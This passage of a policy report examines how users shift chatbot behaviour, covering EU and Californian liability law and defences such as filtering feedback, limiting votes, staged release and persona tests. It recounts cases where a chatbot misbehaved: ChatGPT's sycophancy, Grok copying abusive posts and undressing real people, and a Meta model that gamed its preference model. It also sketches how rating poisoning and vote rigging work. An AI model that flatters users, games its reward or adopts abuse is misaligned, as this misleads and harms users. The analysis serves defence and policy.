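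### How many countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and at least four of the 27 have done so. In late summer, Reed Smith counted Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, with draft laws in another twelve countries. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The German law expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The total may be higher, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were also expected to finish in the autumn.

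Other countries will be late. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Januschewsky found that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Reed Smith had seen no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

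A delay in putting the directive into national law matters because an injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive where that law's wording allows, and a country that misses the deadline may itself owe compensation. But Lena's case would have been longer and less certain in one of those countries.

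### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after release, which include few chatbots. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any feedback loops that remain.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026. An amending package delayed it until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

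A general or companion chatbot is not automatically high-risk, but it could be if it screens job applicants, marks students' exams or infers emotions from a user's voice. Inferring emotions from text alone would not make it high-risk. Article 15(4) therefore probably would not apply to Juno, although the Act separately requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious.

Even for a high-risk chatbot, the rule fits some kinds of drift better than others, because it describes a system that learns from its own biased answers. The forum's false ratings are closer to data poisoning, which Article 15(5) covers as a security problem. In Grok's hostile threads, the model's earlier replies became part of its input, but it did not learn from them.

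If a high-risk chatbot doesn't meet the requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act and someone is hurt, the claimant can ask the court to presume a defect under the product liability directive. The presumption applies only if the requirement was meant to prevent that kind of damage, and the company could dispute whether a rule about biased outputs was meant to prevent self-harm.

### California's narrower rule

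California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a different defence. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company could not avoid liability by saying that Juno had taught itself to encourage self-harm.

The law doesn't create strict liability, so the claimant still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other legal wrong. The law also isn't limited to the kinds of damage in Article 6, so it could apply in a libel case as well as an injury case.

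AB 316 also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's fault. A company in California therefore can't defend itself by blaming the AI, but it can still reduce what it pays by showing that organised users taught the AI the behaviour. Under a separate state rule from 1986, a defendant generally owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If Lena's losses were the same amounts in dollars and a jury put 30% of the fault on the company and 70% on the forum, the company could owe the full $8,000 for costs and lost income but only $3,600 of the $12,000 for pain and suffering. That totals $11,600, whereas the directive would make the company pay the full 20,000.

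## Which design controls the cases call for

Liability law compensates people after a chatbot has harmed them, but developers can stop drift earlier through how they collect data and how they test and release new versions. No single control would have worked in every case since 2016, because users influenced each system at a different point.

| Case | Route of influence | Did users mean harm? | What the developer could have known | Time to correction | Control that would have acted earliest |
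|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Dictated tweets, a trick that others copied, and possibly learning from chats | The organised ones did | People abuse public bots that repeat their words | About 16 hours | Removing "repeat after me" |
| Lee Luda, 2020–21 | Private messages reused as replies | No | Private messages contain insults and secrets | Weeks | Consent and filtering before reuse |
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Ratings used as a reward signal | No | Its own specification discouraged flattery, and research had linked flattery to ratings | About five days | Less weight on ratings, then a sycophancy test |
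| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Posts it read on X | Some did | Grok's instructions had caused trouble in February and May | About 16 hours | No instruction to copy users' tone |
| Character.AI | Characters written by users | A few authors did | A search of its public characters would have found some devoted to suicide | About a year from Garcia's lawsuit to limits on under-18s | Safety rules for every character, and review of promoted ones |
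| Grok's images, 2025–26 | Requests copied in public | Many did, or ignored the harm | Its model could make sexual images, and X users could see which requests worked | About two weeks to a paywall, which did not solve the problem | Refusing to undress real people |

Tay and Grok posted their worst remarks in public, so their owners heard about them within hours. Character.AI's conversations were private, and the company took far longer to act. Developers therefore need to look hardest for problems in private conversations, which outsiders rarely see.

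### Holding user data back before training

A developer can keep users from changing a model on the spot by storing their messages and training on them later. Meta designed BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot it opened to American adults in August 2022, to work this way. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that Meta would train on the data in large batches, never live. Users had to accept the terms, and could untick a box to keep a chat out of the data. Software also checked both the user's and the bot's messages, and the bot changed the subject if either looked unsafe.

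The delay helps only if the developer uses it to sort the data. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained small versions of the bot on the results of the trial. When they added everything users had typed, the share of good replies fell from about 83% to 79%. When they used a second model to mark the bot's past replies as good or bad, and trained on those marks, the share rose to 90.4%. The second model also did the scoring, which probably inflates that figure, but the replies did move closer to answers written by experts. In the final full-size version, 94.4% of replies were good, up from 85.3%.

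Holding data back takes time, and the stored chats are a privacy risk. The delay also doesn't help with data that nobody suspects. OpenAI finished training the April 2025 update before releasing it, but it was looking for ways to use the ratings and wasn't looking for reasons to distrust them.

### Judging contributors as well as messages

One wrong label may be a mistake, but a user who gives nine wrong labels out of ten is probably careless or hostile. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether software could use this difference to separate helpers from trolls. They trained a model on about 200 examples to recognise unsafe messages, with the examples split among simulated users who had about ten each. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

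The best filter against ordinary trolls worked in four steps:

1. It split the examples into groups, and predicted the labels in each group with a model trained on the others.
2. It removed every user whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often.
3. It removed any remaining examples whose label disagreed with the prediction.
4. It trained the final model on what was left.

| Method | Error with no trolls | Error with half ordinary trolls | Error with half "gaslight" trolls |
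|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Judge each message alone | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove whole users only | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Judge users and messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Judging users and messages together removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls. It also threw away a lot of good data, since only 54% of the messages it removed were troll messages.

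Gaslight trolls send only subtly worded unsafe messages and label them all safe. All three filters in the table gave worse results than no filter, perhaps because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages. This is worrying because an organised group that gives a thumbs-up only to subtly harmful answers would behave much the same way.

Filtering out unreliable contributors helped less with real feedback. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of BlenderBot 3's users as adversarial or toxic. They trained a model to predict which replies were good, and removing unreliable users' ratings raised its accuracy from 80.7% to only 82.0%. Training it on paid workers' labels instead raised accuracy to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels.

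Even hostile users gave some honest feedback. Paid workers approved of 80.9% of the replies these users liked, compared with 76.6% of the replies in the same conversations that got no reaction. Someone who swears at a chatbot may still be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so a developer shouldn't discard all of a rude user's ratings.

Newer methods give unreliable raters less weight instead of removing them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the pattern of disagreements and uses the estimate to weight their ratings in training. This works best if the developer can link ratings to individual people, which reduces raters' privacy. Defences against deliberate attacks are less developed. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) offers a method to help protect stored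 ratings from people who flip them to steer a model towards a chosen behaviour, a problem it describes as under-researched.

A filter also can't detect whether a sincere user has good judgment. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives a real example in which a user got past a model's safeguards and then praised its answer. The user may have sincerely liked the answer, but a developer should not train on that praise.

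### Limiting each account's influence

Suppose 10,000 accounts rate a chatbot's answers. An organised group controls 200 of them and votes 50 times from each, while the other 9,800 vote once each.

| Rule | Organised votes | Other votes | Organised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote counts | 10,000 | 9,800 | 50.5% |
| One vote per account | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| One vote per account, after the group adds 9,600 accounts | 9,800 | 9,800 | 50% |

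A limit of one vote per account takes away the group's majority, but the group can regain it by buying more accounts if they are cheap. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* tracks what vendors charge to pass the text-message check for a new account. The average price for X is $0.10, so 9,600 accounts would cost about $960. In Japan, where photo ID rules and SIM costs push the average up to $4.93, they would cost about $47,000. Stricter identity checks make the limit harder to get around, but they also shut out honest people who lack the right documents or want to stay anonymous.

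Even 2% may be too much. The group in the example still has 200 ratings, and a few hundred malicious ratings were enough to shift the small models that Hillel and colleagues tested.

A limit would also have done nothing about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. If 6,000 of 10,000 honest users prefer the flattering answer, it wins 60% of the vote with or without a limit. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which users consistently rated overly agreeable models higher than ordinary ones. When users sincerely prefer flattery, the remedy is to rely less on their ratings. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta did this for its chat characters. Meta took its main reward signal from trained annotators and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help select training examples, because user signals were still noisy after heavy filtering.

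#### Counting agreement between people who usually disagree

X uses a more sophisticated limit in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In a simplified version, each rater has a position from −1 to 1, based on past ratings. The system plots a note's ratings against these positions and draws the best-fitting straight line through them. The note's score is the line's height at 0.

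If everyone at −0.5 rates a note 1 and everyone at 0.5 rates it 0, the score is 0.5. Another thousand people at −0.5 who rate it 1 don't change the score. It reaches 1 only if everyone at 0.5 also rates the note 1.

Attackers can still fake this agreement. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated accounts that first rated old notes to look politically varied, then all supported the same new note. With fewer than ten ratings, such accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-average scores over the threshold for publication. The team estimated that ten accounts would cost $30.50. These figures are for the core formula without X's other safeguards, some of which look for accounts that keep voting together or recheck a note without the most active 0.1% of raters.

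In response, X now also calculates each note's score using only ratings it requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, attackers would need about 100 times as many accounts, which would cost roughly $3,000.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, so the company that makes Grok already has staff who know how to resist an organised crowd. A chatbot developer could borrow random sampling but would have to adapt it, because many people rate the same note, whereas normally only one person reads a private chatbot reply. Showing the same answers to a random panel of users would stop a group from choosing what to rate, though people of every political view may still enjoy flattery.

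Developers also need to protect votes that compare whole models from manipulation. On public rankings, users see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that strategic votes making up less than 2% of the total could lift some models by two or three places. Some of these votes lowered the favoured model's rivals in comparisons that didn't include it. An earlier study, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), tried filtering out suspicious votes, but some attacks still raised a model by more than six places. A company that chose between two personas by open vote would face the same problem.

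### Reading posts without copying their tone

When a chatbot retrieves a post, it should assess the post's claims and answer in its usual manner, never copying the post's style. The software can help by marking each post as a quotation, naming its author and keeping it separate from the developer's instructions. When asked who was in the screenshot of the supposed Cindy Steinberg, Grok could have said that an account using that name had posted cruel comments, and that it couldn't confirm who ran the account or who was in the picture.

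The evidence for labelling posts is thin. xAI traced Grok's behaviour partly to an instruction to match users' tone, and Luo and Laban found that marking who wrote each line stopped models from taking on their partner's role. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) covers the related danger that posts can mislead AI systems doing research on the web. None of this measures how well labels would protect a public chatbot's tone.

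A developer could measure character drift by asking the same harmless question at the end of a friendly thread, a neutral one and a hostile one. The facts in the answer may differ if the threads contain different information, but the persona should stay the same. The main drawback of keeping the persona constant is a duller bot, because joining in a joke sometimes requires copying its style. A developer could allow playful imitation and still rule out imitating abuse.

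### Reviewing popular characters

Human review of user-written characters is most useful just before a character reaches a large audience. An app could let anyone publish a character, screen it with software, and require a person to check it before it appears on the home page or passes, say, 1,000 visitors.

That person should read some test conversations too, since a profile often doesn't show how the model will play the character. At ten minutes a character, one moderator could check 48 in an eight-hour shift. The app should repeat the check when the author edits the character or the company changes the model. Nie and colleagues report that Meta's automatic safety checks run at both points, and that people review characters users have reported.

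A platform that reviews only popular characters will miss a character with a single user, and that user may be a child in crisis. Rules about self-harm and sexual conversations with minors therefore have to apply to every character from the start. Reviewers may also reject dark but harmless fiction, so authors need a way to appeal.

### Tests that can block a release

OpenAI has promised to let personality problems block a launch, and researchers have worked out ways to measure drift between versions. For a drift test to be useful, the developer has to decide what score would stop the release before seeing the results, because otherwise a team under pressure can explain away a bad one.

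Nie and colleagues describe a new version of a Meta model that had learned to produce answers that scored well with a preference-predicting model, rather than answers people liked. The preference model rated the new version's answers above the previous version's for 70.7% of prompts from real users, but for only 43.7% of internal prompts. In a live trial, one of Meta's two main measures of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

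But Meta was testing for engagement, and a flattering persona can be very engaging. A developer that wants to prevent flattery has to test for it. The main production measures that Nie and colleagues list include emojis, positive sentiment and preachiness, but not sycophancy.

Testing also has to cover enough kinds of user. If a model misbehaves only with 2% of people, a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Even a sample that includes two of them may not reveal a pattern. It is better to write test conversations specifically for vulnerable users and report those results separately. This makes testing slower and more expensive, and some good versions of the model will fail by chance.

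### Staged release and fast rollback

In a staged release, a small share of users gets the new version first. With ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, a first stage of 1% would have exposed about 5 million people to the flattery. Meta usually gives a new version to 10% of traffic for a week, which at ChatGPT's size would be about 50 million people. A trial large enough to measure small changes in engagement can expose far more people than necessary to catch a dangerous persona, so the developer should begin with a smaller one.

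OpenAI tried the update on a small group first, and the group liked it. Releasing an update in stages limits how many people a fault can reach, but finding the fault still depends on measuring the right thing.

To roll back quickly, a developer has to keep the old version ready to run, along with its system prompt and any code that adds to the prompt. This costs money, and rolling back also removes any improvements in the new version. It can't undo everything. For example, the "MechaHitler" jokes stayed online after xAI had fixed Grok's instructions.

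### Published baselines and incident reports

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a published specification lets people outside the company tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models with the Model Spec, using a small number of examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible.

A mismatch between a model's behaviour and its specification isn't always drift. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model may not match it yet. When training teaches a model something that contradicts the Spec, the company treats this as a serious bug, but may fix it by changing either the model or the Spec. Outsiders therefore need dated copies of the specification and test results for each release.

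A useful incident report would cover how the influence entered, when the company noticed, how many people the fault reached, which tests missed it, and what evidence supports the explanation. Of the companies in the first table, OpenAI came closest with its second post on flattery.

Companies have reasons to withhold reports, since a report can help both attackers and people who want to sue. X publishes the code and ratings for Community Notes. That openness would help an attacker plan the fake agreement that Selvam and colleagues describe, but it also let the researchers find the weakness and help fix it.

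### Asking the public on purpose

Users can also shape a persona openly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Anthropic turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different method. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, gave each 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, and asked them to rank four possible answers to each prompt and explain their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

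OpenAI's researchers and models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants judged answers to prompts OpenAI had chosen rather than replies about their own lives, so they had less reason than ordinary users to reward flattery.

This is not drift, because the developer decided on every change. But the developer's decision alone doesn't make public influence legitimate. If a company knowingly adopted whatever a bot army had voted for, that wouldn't be drift either, but few people would think it fair. The two projects have a better claim to legitimacy because participants knew what they were influencing. OpenAI also explained that it might refuse what participants wanted, and it recruited them, so a forum's members could not simply flood the process.

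OpenAI's version is still closer to consultation than to democracy. Participants all had to read English, about a third lived in the United States, and the company never asked them whether its final wording matched what they meant. The 80% figure also measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading. Asking the same people to approve or reject the final text would be an easy improvement.

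### What the law requires, and what companies have promised

| Control | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against sexual images of real people | Required in the EU and in Minnesota, where xAI is challenging the law |
| Assessing and reducing risks on very large platforms | Required in the EU |
| A protocol for preventing self-harm content on companion chatbots | Required in California |
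| Managing feedback loops in high-risk AI | Required in the EU from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Persona tests that can block a release | Promised by OpenAI |
| Published baselines | Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Filtering chats before training, and screening new characters | Meta's stated practice |
| Rules on how a chatbot uses retrieved posts | In Grok's prompt since July 2025, but xAI can change it at any time |
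| Limits on each account's influence over training | Mostly argued for |
| Public incident reports after drift | Mostly argued for, though OpenAI and xAI have published explanations |

The EU's product liability rules give a company that retrains its own chatbot a strong reason to adopt these controls, because the company can be liable for dangerous behavior that the chatbot learns after release. The rules don't prescribe any of the controls, however.

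No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026). The group campaigns for a legal duty of care that would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors and publish safety test results. It argues that voluntary promises are too easy to abandon, and says large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

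A duty of care seems better than a law that lists controls. Filters that worked on ordinary trolls in 2022 failed on gaslight trolls, and a statute requiring such filters would soon be out of date. The case for an explicit rule is strongest for persona testing, at least for services with millions of users, because testing is useful however the influence enters. The law could require a company to test, publish the results and explain any decision to release despite a bad score, without dictating the chatbot's personality.

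### Minority users, freedom and small developers

Filters can silence people who are right but outnumbered. Suppose 95 of 100 raters think a phrase is harmless, while five recognise it as a slur against their community. A filter like the one Ju and colleagues tested would learn the majority's view and might remove the five as trolls.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They see inconsistency as a sign that many recorded answers aren't real preferences, which is a fairer reason to discount someone than disagreement with the majority. The five people in the example would pass a consistency test. Still, because filtering can change so many verdicts, a developer should check which groups a filter removes and have people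 review a sample of the removals.

Requiring agreement across political camps doesn't fully protect minorities either. Community Notes places raters on a single scale that mostly reflects political orientation, so it can overlook a group whose disagreement has nothing to do with left and right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether training should serve the average user, particular groups or each person separately. Better statistics can't settle that question, so developers should say which option they chose.

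Tight control can also make chatbots bland and take choices away from adults. The best approach is to control what reaches other people more strictly than what someone asks for privately. OpenAI's Model Spec already lets a user ask for a roast, even though the default is not to insult people. That user's request shouldn't change the default for everyone else. Some limits must apply in private too, such as those on encouraging suicide or undressing real people in images. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several personas side by side, which would give users more choice without making one group's favourite the standard, but they say the idea still needs testing on real users.

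Small developers have a fair complaint about cost. Meta's researchers had about 23,000 messages labelled for BlenderBot 3, with three paid workers judging each. At a hypothetical 50 cents per judgment, that would cost roughly $34,000, which is little for Meta but a lot for a two-person company. Other precautions cost very little. Small developers can decline to train on users' chats and ratings, keep the previous version ready, publish a page on how their chatbot should behave, and run a fixed set of test conversations before each update.

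A developer's obligations should increase with the number of people its persona reaches. The number of employees is a poor guide to audience size, since Scatter Lab and Character Technologies were both small companies with very large audiences. A company that can't afford to check what it offers to that many people can limit sign-ups until it can.
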